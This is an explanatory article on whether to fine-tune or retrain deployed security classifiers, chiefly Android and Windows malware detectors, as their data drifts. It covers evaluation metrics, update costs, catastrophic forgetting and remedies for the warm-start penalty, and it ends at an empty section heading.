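# Fine-tuning or retraining a deployed security classifier on drifted data

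## Why does a deployed security classifier need updating, and what are the options?

A security classifier learns from labelled examples to sort items, such as Windows programs, Android apps or chatbot requests, into harmful and harmless. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens what goes into a language model or comes out of it. Because a security classifier learns from examples instead of using handwritten rules, it can flag a file that no analyst has seen. But its examples come from one period, and attackers and software developers keep producing new attacks and software after that period ends.

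Commercial antivirus products use classifiers as part of a series of checks. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order, as far as outsiders can infer it. The product first compares the file with a list of known byte patterns, or signatures, which takes hundredths of a second. Next, a classifier examines the file without running it, in fractions of a second. Last, another classifier watches the program run in an isolated environment, which often takes several seconds. An analyst can add a signature without changing the others, but a classifier's verdicts all depend on the same large set of numbers, so an update aimed at one new threat can change the verdict on unrelated files. Because vendors disclose so little, most published measurements come from academic detectors tested in isolation.

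### How a classifier is trained and scored

Training starts from features, the measurements that turn an item into a row of numbers. Drebin, a widely used scheme for Android apps, records the answers to a very large number of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the app requests the phone's location. Each example also needs a label, which researchers usually take from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 antivirus products. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, labels an app as malware if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. It excludes apps flagged by one to three products.

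A neural network turns the features into a probability p that the item is malicious, using adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how wrong those probabilities are. The standard choice for two classes is binary cross-entropy. For n examples with labels y (1 for malware, 0 for harmless), it is

loss = −(1/n) · Σ [ y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any example. A malware sample scored at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one scored at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. The training program takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, moves all the weights slightly and goes on to the next batch. The learning rate sets the size of each move. One full pass over the training set is an epoch, so a million files in batches of 1,000 give 1,000 moves per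 epoch. The loss covers only the examples in the training set, so training can turn a correct verdict on a file outside the set into a wrong one.

A small example shows how researchers score the result. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware, and flags 80, of which 60 are malware and 20 are harmless. The 10% malware share is roughly what Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) settled on for Android apps in *TESSERACT* after comparing several industry and academic estimates.

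- Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 60/80 = 0.75.
- Recall, the share of threats caught, is 60/100 = 0.60.
- The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.
- The false positive rate, the share of harmless items flagged, is 20/900 = 2.2%.

Plain accuracy would be 94%, but a program that never raised an alarm would reach 90%. F1 can also mislead, because it depends on the share of malware in the data. If the same detector ran on 1,000 apps of which 900 were malware, precision would climb to nearly 1 while recall stayed at 0.60, so F1 would rise to 0.75 although the detector was no better. Kan and colleagues found this inflation in real detectors, so F1 scores from data sets with different shares of malware are not directly comparable.

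A security classifier can miss malware or raise false alarms, and both errors do harm. One missed ransomware sample can bring down an organisation's machines. False alarms do slower damage because users who see too many stop heeding the warnings, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026). Blocking a legitimate program also costs vendors money and damages their reputation, so they keep allowlists of known harmless files. Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when a classifier checks thousands of files. *DRMD* (2025), a study of Android detection, cites an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day and a manual review capacity of about 80 samples a day for an average company. If a tenth of those apps were malware, a false positive rate of 2.2% would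 produce about 200 false alarms a day. Many detection tasks require a rate below 0.1%, according to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3.2 million files.

### Why accuracy decays after release

Concept drift is change over time in the data a deployed model receives, so that what it learned fits less and less well. Kan and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance time decay, and they showed that splitting training and test data at random can hide it. They used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, a tenth of them malware. With a random split, Drebin's linear classifier scored an F1 of 0.85, but when trained on 2014 alone and tested on the following four years, it scored 0.47. A neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The random split hides the decay because the training set contains examples from the future, including early members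 of families (groups of related malware) that the classifier would not yet have encountered in deployment.

The drop is steeper over a longer span. Haque and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. LightGBM, which builds ensembles of decision trees, reached an F1 of 97.5% on held-out apps from those two years, but averaged 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 47.2% on apps from 2018 to 2025. The share of malware it missed rose from under 2% to 64%. Scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–2022 and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Not every detector degrades this quickly. Joyce and colleagues tested LightGBM on files that first appeared one to twelve weeks after its training data ended, and it still caught 94.5% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

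New malware accounts for much of the decay. Families rise and fade, as Dowgin gave way to Artemis in the Android data of *TIF* (2025), and malware authors also disguise existing code. The Android trojan SoumniBot, for instance, scrambles the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. To isolate the effect of new families, Joyce and colleagues tested a detector on 75 families absent from its training data. The area under the precision-recall curve, a summary score with a maximum of 1, was 0.90 on this test, compared with 0.997 on the whole test set. Part of the gap arises because the new-family test had 2,709 malicious files and 303,000 harmless ones, and precision falls when malware is scarce. Even so, the detector handled derivatives of known families much better than new families.

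Harmless software changes too, and researchers disagree about how much this affects detectors. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, say that it typically has little effect. An older experiment, in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022), fits that view: a linear classifier's average score for harmless apps barely changed, while its average score for malware moved to the harmless side after ten months. In the LAMDA tests, the false positive rate fell. But *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) found that false alarms rose between 2016 and 2019 for most of the detectors it compared. Missed malware is the larger problem in most of these measurements, but an operator who has to stay below 0.1% false positives cannot assume that the false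 positive rate will remain stable.

The features themselves can also go out of date. *Is It Overkill?*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, illustrates this with a toy ransomware detector that uses two features, how often a program writes to disk and how complex its code is. If new ransomware writes ten times as often, the data has changed but the existing features still capture the change. If it starts using an encryption library that did not exist before, only a new feature could record that. To measure which kind of change matters more, the researchers retrained two versions of an Android detector every month from 2015 to 2021, one with the 20,000 features chosen in the first three months and the other with a newly chosen set each month. The number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, yet the two versions performed almost identically, and the fixed set did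 slightly better in the later years. Results on Windows files were similar. New features helped only when the detector learned from its own unreliable predictions instead of true labels. An operator can therefore usually keep the old feature set and avoid training a new network from scratch, which a brand-new set would require because a network built for one set of inputs does not fit another.

Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. Recurring drift affects how to update a detector, because one that learns new malware but forgets old malware would be exposed when the old malware returns. *Towards a Fair Comparison* attributes sudden recoveries in detectors' scores to old behaviour becoming popular again. Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *SEED* that individual samples go stale quickly, while families and their code persist and return.

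### Two choices that "fine-tune or retrain" runs together

Practitioners tend to frame the choice as fine-tuning or retraining. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the deployed model, usually for a few epochs at a low learning rate. Training from scratch means discarding the deployed weights and starting again, either from random weights or, for a classifier built on a language model, from the pretrained base model, which has not yet been trained to classify. Both terms leave open what data the operator trains on, and "retraining" is looser still. Ghiani and colleagues use it both for training on old and new samples together and for training on new samples alone, and the monthly retraining in *Is It Overkill?* used only the previous three months of data.

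The options are clearer if we treat which weights to start from and which data to train on as separate decisions. Suppose a vendor trained a detector on apps from 2021 to 2025 and now has labelled apps from January 2026.

| Training data | Start from the old weights (warm start) | Start from fresh weights (from scratch) |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | New-data-only fine-tuning: continue training the deployed detector for a few epochs on the January apps. | Discard the detector and train another on the January apps alone. |
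| New data plus a sample of the old | Fine-tuning with replay: continue training on the January apps mixed with 20,000 stored apps from 2021–2025. | Train another detector on the January apps and the same 20,000 stored apps. |
| All old and new data | Joint training from a warm start: continue training on every app from 2021 to January 2026. | Joint training from scratch: train another detector on every app from 2021 to January 2026. |

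Joint training (the bottom row) uses all the old and new data together, and researchers treat it as the reference point for what an update could achieve. People usually compare fine-tuning on new data alone (top left) with retraining from scratch on all the data (bottom right). These methods differ in both starting weights and training data, so an operator can't tell from the comparison which one made the difference. Fine-tuning on new data alone takes the fewest resources but does nothing to protect earlier detections, while retraining from scratch on all the data takes the most. Ghiani and colleagues consider training on everything impractical for antivirus vendors, whose archives can grow to billions of examples. Most networks can't continue from their existing weights (the left column) if the feature set changes, and an operator who has deleted the old data can train only on new data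 (the top row).

Many deployed detectors are ensembles of decision trees rather than neural networks. LightGBM, the benchmark model in *EMBER2024*, builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Operators usually refit the whole ensemble, so they mainly have to choose which data to use, rather than which weights to start from. Tree ensembles need updating just as much as neural networks. In the LAMDA tests, a neural network's F1 fell from 97.2% to 56.6% and then 47.6%, and LightGBM's F1 fell in almost the same way. However, the comparison of old and fresh starting weights and the evidence on forgetting mostly concern neural networks.

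### Three settings in which a model learns over time

Continual learning, the study of updating models step by step, sorts problems into three settings, and a remedy that works in one can fail in another. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) defines the settings by what changes and by what information the model has when it makes a prediction.

In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same while the data changes, as when a detector sorts each month's apps into malware and harmless. In class-incremental learning, new classes are added over time, and the model must tell all classes apart, including ones that never appeared together in training. Ghiani and colleagues place malware family classification in this setting. Joyce and colleagues counted 6,787 families in files from little more than a year, and 3,124 of those had five or fewer examples.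 In task-incremental learning, the model faces separate tasks and always knows which one it is on. An engineer can then give each task its own network, which prevents forgetting entirely.

Van de Ven and colleagues showed how much accuracy differs between the settings by splitting a standard set of handwritten digits into five pairs and training one network on each pair in turn, with nothing to stop it forgetting the earlier ones. Final accuracy was 84% when the network was told which pair it was looking at, and 60% when it only had to make the same two-way choice for every pair, where guessing would score 50%. When it had to name the digit out of all ten, accuracy was 20%, about what a network would get by recognising only the last pair. Training on all five pairs together gave over 98% in all three settings.

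Ghiani and colleagues set the task-incremental case aside as unrealistic for malware, because files don't come labeled with their period or family. A guard model can face either of the other two cases. The problem is domain-incremental when requests it already has to block appear in new wordings, and class-incremental when a policy adds a new category of forbidden content with its own label.

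## What does an update cost?

Every update takes computing time, labels, tests of the new version, and storage for the data that the operator keeps:

cost of one update = E × N × c + labelling + testing + storage

Training costs E × N × c, where E is the number of epochs, N is the number of training samples, and c is the cost of processing one sample once. For example, ten epochs on 10 million files require 100 million passes, each costing c. The starting weights mainly affect E, because a network that already detects most malware usually needs fewer epochs than one trained from scratch. The choice of training data determines N, and c depends on the size of the network and the price of the hardware.

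### Why full retraining gets dearer every week

Suppose a vendor has 10 million labelled samples, adds 0.2 million a week and releases an update every week for a year. (The numbers are invented.) After k weeks the archive holds 10 + 0.2k million samples. Training from scratch on all of it for ten epochs takes 102 million passes in the first week and 204 million in the last. The total for the year is

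10 × [10 × 52 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + … + 52)] = 10 × [520 + 275.6] = 7,956 million passes

More generally, with N₀ samples at the start, n new ones per update and T updates, full retraining takes E × [N₀T + nT(T + 1)/2] passes in total. The first term grows linearly with T, and the second grows quadratically because each update processes all the earlier additions again. The second term overtakes the first after about 2N₀/n updates, or 100 weeks here. Fine-tuning for e epochs on new data alone takes e × n × T passes, which grows only linearly.

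| Weekly update | Year 1, million passes | Years 1–5, million passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten epochs on all data, from scratch | 7,956 | 93,860 |
| Two epochs on all data, from the old weights | 1,591 | 18,772 |
| Two epochs on new data plus a 20% sample of the old | 335 | 3,838 |
| Two epochs on new data plus an equal number of old samples | 41.6 | 208 |
| Two epochs on new data alone | 20.8 | 104 |

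In the first year, training from scratch takes 382 times as many passes as fine-tuning on new data alone. A factor of 5 comes from the extra epochs and a factor of 76 from the extra data. Continuing from the old weights but still training on everything reduces the passes only by the factor of 5, and the total still grows with the square of time. The total for the 20% sample does too, because the sample grows with the archive. That total grows in proportion to time only if the number of old samples in each update stays fixed. *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), which studies classifiers that look for attacks in the traffic of connected devices, includes such a limit by requiring the detector to minimise its error over all periods so far within a set memory budget and a set amount of forgetting.

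Training from scratch can also keep taking little compute if the operator discards old data. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes retraining on the full history from retraining on a sliding window of the newest data. If the vendor in the example trained from scratch each week on its latest 10 million samples, an update would always take 100 million passes. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists both periodic training from scratch on a window of data and fine-tuning that keeps the old weights among the methods used for intrusion detection.

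If the vendor retrained from scratch every four weeks instead of every week, the year's total would fall from 7,956 million passes to 2,028 million. Fine-tuning on new data alone would still take 20.8 million, because each sample gets two passes whether it arrives in a weekly or a monthly batch. *MemStream* (2021) reports a result consistent with this for a detector of unusual network traffic, which its developers fine-tuned at regular intervals over more than a million records. Fine-tuning more often made the detector much better at ranking attacks above normal traffic, and the difference in time was negligible.

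### What a security company pays

In 2021, the security company Sophos gave a rare account of a vendor's costs. In Part 1 of *Catastrophic Forgetting*, its researcher Hillary Sanders wrote that the computing to train one model from scratch cost thousands of dollars, depending on the model. Retraining twenty models weekly at $2,000 each would cost about two million dollars a year. Training took days or weeks, depending on the hardware. A later summary, Sophos' *Catastrophic Forgetting Explained*, estimates that a full retrain takes about one week, while an update should ideally take about one hour. A detector that takes a week to retrain is already a week out of date when released. Part 2 of Sophos' *Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) offers a compromise, which is to fine-tune on equal amounts of old and new data. This takes only twice as long as fine-tuning on new data alone, while a full retrain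 takes at least ten times as long.

Hardware and models have changed since 2021, so the ratios are more useful now than the prices, but the prices can still give a rough cost for the worked example. Sophos trained on hundreds of millions of files. If a $2,000 run made ten passes over 200 million of them, one pass over a million files cost $1. At that rate, the vendor in the example would pay about $8,000 a year to retrain one detector from scratch every week, and about $21 to fine-tune it on new data alone. The $8,000 might not matter to a company with one detector and 10 million files, but Sophos had twenty models and a far larger archive.

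Vendors also receive far more files than the example assumes. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, up 7% on the year before. The company's figure for 2026 is 522,000, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«كاسبرسكي»: اكتشاف 522 ألف ملف خبيث يومياً في 2026* (2026). That is about 3.7 million a week, or eighteen times the example's intake, before counting any harmless software. People often cite the German testing institute AV-TEST's *Malware* page, which reports over 450,000 new malicious and potentially unwanted programs a day, but the page gave the same number in April 2022, so it is a poor guide to current volumes. VirusTotal processes over a million files a day, as Ghiani and colleagues note, though many are harmless.

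A vendor can train on a sample of the files it receives. The storage estimates in Sophos' summary assume that a vendor keeps a quarter of each month's new malware. Sampling reduces every term in the formula, but it may leave few examples of a rare family in the training set.

### Labels, tuning, tests and storage

Labels can cost more than computing. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) simulates a company that starts with a year of labelled apps, about 30,000, and then has analysts label only the 50 to 400 new apps each month on which the detector is least certain. With 50 labels a month, the paper's detector averaged an F1 of 89.2% on apps from mid-2013 to 2018. A plain neural network, retrained from scratch each month, needed 400 labels a month to do as well. At the 80 manual reviews a day that *DRMD* cites, 400 labels take five days and 50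 take less than one.

The choice of samples to label matters as well as the number. In June 2014, both Chen, Ding and Wagner's detector and a simpler linear one missed every sample of the Mecor ransomware family, which made up 47% of the malware they missed that month. The first detector's selection method picked Mecor samples for labelling, and the detector's F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94 by July. The linear detector's method picked none, and that detector's F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

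At 80 samples a day, labeling the worked example's weekly intake of 0.2 million samples by hand would take almost seven years, so a vendor would have to rely on automatic labels for nearly all of them. Even Chen, Ding and Wagner's experiment simulated its analysts with VirusTotal labels, on the assumption that antivirus verdicts become correct over time. An operator who wants to update this week has to either use verdicts that may still change or wait.

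Someone also has to choose the learning rate, the number of epochs and other settings, and the best settings for the first version may not suit the updates. Chen, Ding and Wagner compared two tree-based detectors, one with 100 trees and one with 60. The larger scored slightly higher on apps from the starting year (99.7% against 99.5%) but lower over six months of updates (88.6% against 89.5%). They therefore chose settings by simulating those months. The options for their own detector make 768 combinations. If each update took ten minutes, trying every combination over six monthly updates would take one graphics processor about a month. The 66 monthly updates in the actual test would take 11 hours.

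When an update is small, testing can take more passes than training. If the vendor in the example checked each weekly version on a million stored files, it would make 52 million test passes a year, against 20.8 million training passes for fine-tuning on new data alone. A test pass takes less compute than a training pass, because the classifier computes a verdict without adjusting its weights, but thorough testing still reduces the saving from a short update.

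Storage is the easiest cost to estimate. The public repository MalShare held 10.8 million samples in 4.2 terabytes in September 2026, according to its *Platform Statistics*. At that average of about 390 kilobytes per file, the example's archive would start at 3.9 terabytes and roughly double within a year. Features take much less space. Chen, Ding and Wagner used 1,159 yes-or-no features for one data set and 16,978 for another, or about 145 bytes and 2 kilobytes per app. Ten million apps would need 1.5 to 21 gigabytes. An operator who keeps only the features cannot compute different ones later, but the comparison in *Is It Overkill?* suggests that different features are rarely necessary.

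### How many epochs researchers use

The worked example assumed ten epochs from scratch and two for an update. Security researchers often use far more epochs, and the gap between first training and an update is usually narrower. The table below includes two detectors that Chen, Ding and Wagner trained both from scratch and from the old weights. One is the plain neural network, and the other is CADE, which learns to place similar apps close together before classifying them. In all their experiments, Chen, Ding and Wagner trained each update on the labelled archive plus the newly labelled apps.

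| Detector and data | First training | Each update |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Ding and Wagner's detector, apps from 2012–2018 | 250 epochs | 100 epochs, from the old weights |
| The same, apps from 2019–2021 | 200 | 50, from the old weights |
| Plain network, 2012–2018 | 50 | 50, from scratch |
| The same | 25 | 25, from the old weights |
| Plain network, 2019–2021 | 25 | 25, from scratch |
| The same | 25 | 25, from the old weights |
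| CADE, 2012–2018 | 150 | 150, from scratch |
| The same | 250 | 50, from the old weights |
| CADE, 2019–2021 | 100 | 100, from scratch |
| The same | 100 | 50, from the old weights |
| Ghiani and colleagues, Android apps in three-month batches | 30 | 30, from the old weights, on new data or on all data |

For the plain network, continuing from the old weights halved the number of epochs on the older apps but did not reduce it on the newer ones. For CADE, it cut the number to a third on the older apps and to half on the newer ones. These savings are smaller than the factor of 5 in the worked example, but larger ones are probably possible. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best F1 rather than the fewest epochs, and they tried no update shorter than 25 epochs for the plain network or 50 for CADE and their own detector.

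A warm start doesn't always take less computation than training from scratch. Updating Chen, Ding and Wagner's own detector on the older data took 100 epochs over about 30,000 apps, or about 3 million sample passes. Training the plain network from scratch took 50 epochs, or about 1.5 million sample passes.

Ghiani and colleagues used 30 epochs for every run, so their set-up isolates the effect of the amount of data. One of their data sets has twelve batches of 5,000 training apps. Fine-tuning on each new batch alone takes a total of 1.8 million passes over individual apps, while training on all data so far at each step takes 11.7 million. The archive started empty, so the 6.5-fold difference comes entirely from repeated training on earlier batches.

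Chen, Ding and Wagner needed ten minutes on one graphics processor (an NVIDIA A5000) to train or update their detector on the older apps, and they concluded that time was unlikely to prevent deployment. Sophos needed a week. The academic detector was a small network with about a thousand inputs, and its first training set had 30,533 apps, not hundreds of millions of files. If ten minutes covers the first run of 250 epochs, the processor handled nearly 13,000 samples a second. At that speed, a year of weekly retraining from scratch in the worked example would take about seven days. Whether full retraining is practical therefore depends heavily on the size of the operator's model and archive.

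Website fingerprinting researchers have tried much smaller updates. A fingerprinting classifier uses the pattern of a person's encrypted traffic to guess which site they are visiting. It is an attacker's tool, but it faces the same drift because websites keep changing. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) trained such classifiers for 30 epochs on traffic to 102 sites, then fine-tuned them 270 or 480 days later on only ten labelled recordings per site. The results varied widely. TF, which is designed to learn from few examples, reached only 43% accuracy after 480 days, while RF and ARES, two general-purpose classifiers, held up best.

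*SCSM* (2026) used the same number of labels, ten per site for 200 sites, and fine-tuned every week from the same pretrained model rather than from the previous week's version. This keeps the work per update about the same and prevents forgetting from building up from one week to the next. The correct site was among the classifier's top three guesses 77.0% to 81.8% of the time over the six weeks. *Adaptive Webpage Fingerprinting from TLS Traces* (2020) avoids retraining altogether. It trained a network once to turn each recording into a set of coordinates, with similar recordings close together. To adapt, the operator collects about 100 recordings per page and runs them through the unchanged network, so nearly all the work is in gathering data.

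### A ransomware detector updated in 80 seconds

In *Towards Low-Latency and Adaptive Ransomware Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, Pan, Shu and Alemayoh (2025) measured how long an update takes and how much accuracy the detector loses on older threats. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, so a detector has to catch it within moments of launch. They read the processor's logs of a program's activity every 50 milliseconds and collected 2,100 traces, half from harmless programs and half from six ransomware families, including WannaCry and Ryuk.

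Their detector has two parts. The first is an encoder, a network that turns a trace into a compact description. They trained it for 400 epochs to give similar descriptions to programs of the same class, with a penalty for taking a long time to tell ransomware from harmless programs. The second is a classifier, trained for 500 epochs. They designed it by training a large network with several alternative components in each layer and removing the least useful ones. The encoder took 0.3 hours to train, and the design search took 1.2 hours. An update keeps the design and adjusts only the weights.

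To test updating, Pan and colleagues trained each detector on three randomly chosen families, measured its accuracy on the other three, and retrained it until it converged. They compared their detector with three existing ones: SIA, which examines files without running them, and Ratafia and SCL, which learn from programs' behaviour.

| Detector | New families, before → after | Earlier families, before → after | Loss on earlier families | Retraining time |
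|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 63.4% → 70.2% | 80.1% → 76.3% | 3.8 points | 274.5 s |
| Ratafia | 70.5% → 78.4% | 85.4% → 84.1% | 1.3 points | 1,191.0 s |
| SCL | 76.2% → 84.6% | 91.2% → 89.7% | 1.5 points | 579.2 s |
| Pan and colleagues' detector | 81.0% → 94.1% | 95.6% → 94.8% | 0.8 points | 79.8 s |

The new detector was the fastest to update and gained the most on new families. Its update time of 79.8 seconds excludes the encoder's first training and the design search, which together took as long as 68 updates but only have to be done once. The four detectors also differ in design and input data, so measuring how much time an operator saves by keeping the old weights would require training the same detector from scratch as well.

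Pan and colleagues call the losses of 1.3 to 3.8 points in three existing detectors catastrophic forgetting, and describe their own detector, which lost 0.8 points, as strongly resilient. Catastrophic forgetting normally means a large loss, and 1.3 points is a small one. Ratafia lost only half a point more than the new detector, which would be one trace in a test of 200. All four detectors gained more on the new families than they lost on the old ones. But the experiment covers one update, and a vendor that releases weekly would make 52 a year, each of which could reduce accuracy on older families.

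## If all the old data is still available, is it better to continue from the old weights or start again?

Training every update on all the old and new data mostly avoids forgetting and requires a large N in the cost formula. Continuing from the old weights should save epochs, but in image classification, networks trained this way often ended up less accurate than networks trained from scratch on the same data. Researchers have since found ways to remove this accuracy loss and keep part of the saving, though they tested them mainly on images. The most direct comparison on malware shows no clear accuracy loss from continuing.

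### The warm-start penalty

Ash and Adams ran the standard experiment in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019, published at NeurIPS 2020). They randomly split a set of training images in half, trained a model on one half until it stopped improving, and then continued training it on all the images. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on all the images from random weights. Because the split was random, drift between the halves cannot explain the results.

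The experiments used three models: ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network; a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of the type common in malware detectors; and logistic regression, which gives each input one weight and adds up the results. The images came from CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house-number digits) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes). SGD and Adam are two standard rules for updating the weights to reduce the loss. The table gives accuracy on held-out images, first for training from scratch and then for the warm start.

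| Model and rule | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2% → 51.7% | 89.4% → 87.5% | 18.2% → 15.5% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% → 74.4% | 93.6% → 93.5% | 41.4% → 35.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron, SGD | 39.0% → 37.4% | 76.5% → 75.4% | 10.3% → 9.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron, Adam | 39.4% → 36.1% | 76.7% → 69.4% | 11.6% → 9.9% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% → 39.6% | 28.0% → 28.0% | 16.9% → 16.3% |
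| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% → 33.3% | 22.4% → 22.2% | 10.2% → 9.9% |

With a warm start, the two neural networks lost up to 7.3 points compared with training from scratch, and logistic regression lost less than one. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet trained with Adam scored 70.5% after the first half of the data, 74.4% after the warm start and 78.0% from scratch, so the warm start achieved only about half the gain of training from scratch. The ResNets fitted their training images perfectly either way, so an operator who watched only the training loss would not notice the difference.

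The penalty was smaller when the first round had used more of the data. That favours a vendor like the one in the worked example, whose first weekly batch adds only 2% to the archive. But small penalties can build up. When Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time to a ResNet's training data and continued from the previous weights each time, the ResNet fell further behind one trained from scratch as the data accumulated. A network trained on film reviews, added 1,000 at a time, also did significantly worse with warm starts.

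### Why a good starting point can lead to a worse network

The old weights have little effect on the final logistic regression model because its loss is convex. Plotted against the weights, the loss forms a single bowl, and training moves towards the bottom from any starting point. The old weights mainly affect how long training takes. The same holds for other linear models with a convex loss, such as Drebin's linear classifier for Android apps. A neural network's loss has many low points. Several of them can fit the training data perfectly and still give different results on new items, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches.

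Tuning the batch size and learning rate did not solve the problem. Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates. Some warm-started networks matched training from scratch, but they took about as long to train, which removed the reason for a warm start. Their final weights correlated little with their starting weights, so training had in effect overwritten the old solution. A penalty on large weights helped both kinds of network but did not close the gap between them. At the strongest penalty, training from scratch reached 72.7% accuracy and the warm start 63.9%. Stopping the first round early did not help either, since a few epochs on half the data were enough to lower the final accuracy.

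Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn from new data. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) divides it into loss of trainability, where the network can no longer reduce its training loss, and loss of generalizability, where it still fits the training data but does worse on items outside it. Ash and Adams measured loss of generalizability.

The causes are still uncertain. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, list several suspects from earlier work:

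- Some neurons go dormant, meaning that they produce almost no output for any input.
- The weights grow very large.
- The features that a layer computes become near-copies of one another.
- The loss surface becomes so sharply curved that training on new data is unstable.

They also mention small first data sets and noisy labels. Noisy labels matter for malware, where first-week verdicts may still change. Slow drift may be less harmful, however. Most experiments switch abruptly from one data set to another, and according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), the loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the data changes gradually. Malware drift can be gradual or abrupt, so this finding applies to only some of it.

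### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams proposed a remedy that changes only the starting weights:

1. Multiply every old weight by a number λ between 0 and 1.
2. Add a small amount of random noise to each weight. In practice, this means adding a scaled-down copy of a freshly initialised network.
3. Train on all the data as usual.

starting weight = λ × old weight + noise

With λ = 1 and no noise, this is an ordinary warm start, and with λ = 0 it is training from scratch. In the experiment that added 1,000 new images at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as training from scratch and took much less time. Somewhat smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than training from scratch and were still faster.

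Ash and Adams suggest that shrinking the old weights works because it evens out the influence of old and new examples. Suppose a detector has three layers, ReLU neurons (which pass on positive values and block negative ones) and no added constants. Before shrinking, it gives an old malware sample a raw score of +4, a probability of 0.982, and a new malware sample a score of −4, a probability of 0.018. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to an example's score is as large as the gap between its label and its probability. The new sample's gradient is therefore about 55 times as large as the old one's, so training concentrates on the new data.

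Multiplying all the weights by 0.6 multiplies each score by 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The scores become +0.86 and −0.86, and the probabilities 0.70 and 0.30. Neither verdict changes, but the new sample now pushes only 2.4 times as hard as the old one. Shrinking makes the network less confident without erasing what it learned. Real networks have added constants and other components, so the verdicts can change a little, but in Ash and Adams's tests only heavy shrinking did damage.

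Adding noise without shrinking the weights worked badly. In one experiment, a plain warm start took 13.6 minutes and reached 50.8% accuracy, while training from scratch took 34.0 minutes and reached 55.2%. Adding enough noise to raise the warm start's accuracy to 54.4% increased its training time to 165.3 minutes.

Shrinking too little leaves the penalty in place, and shrinking too much throws away useful weights. Han and colleagues designed FIRE to avoid having to choose λ. For each layer's table of weights W, FIRE looks for the closest table V that satisfies a condition called isometry:

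minimise ‖W − V‖² subject to VᵀV = I

Here ‖W − V‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, and I is the identity matrix. A layer stretches some patterns in its input and squeezes others. The condition makes the layer scale them all equally, as good random starting weights do, and the minimisation keeps the new table as close as possible to the old one. The exact solution is V = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), and a fast approximation adds less than 1% to training time. With the old data available throughout, FIRE did better than both plain continued training and the standard resets on images, a small language model and reinforcement-learning tasks.

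### Raising the learning rate when training resumes

Training usually starts with a high learning rate and lowers it step by step. If an operator resumes at the low final rate, the weights can move only a little, and the network may stay near its old solution. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and then on the full set for 160 epochs. Final accuracy dropped as the first phase got longer. Higher learning rates at the start of the second phase gave better results, and resetting the rate to its initial value eliminated the drop.

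Resetting the nominal learning rate may not be enough, because weights tend to grow during training. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passed between layers, so doubling the weights leaves the output nearly unchanged but halves the relative effect of a step of a given size. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, therefore use the effective learning rate. For plain gradient descent, this is the learning rate divided by the square of the weights' overall size, and for rules like Adam, it is the learning rate divided by that size. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter under gradient descent and to half under Adam.

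Lyle and colleagues trained image networks for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, then for 70 more on all of it. When they rescaled the weights to their original size during training and raised the learning rate again for the second phase, the final accuracy was the same regardless of how much data the network had started with. In a further test, an algorithm monitored the loss for sudden changes to decide when to raise the rate. This also closed the accuracy gap, but the full benefit came only when the weights could not grow.

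These two experiments show how to recover accuracy, but not that continuing from the old weights shortens training. Pawlak's second phase ran for 160 epochs on the full data, and Lyle and colleagues' second phase was as long as their first. A high learning rate also changes the network more, and average accuracy can hide the side effects. When Pawlak degraded the images of only some classes in the first phase, the errors concentrated in those classes while overall accuracy stayed high, and resetting the learning rate helped less. A malware detector could have the same problem with a few families whose early data was poor, and an operator would notice only by checking scores for each family.

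### Equal accuracy at about half the compute

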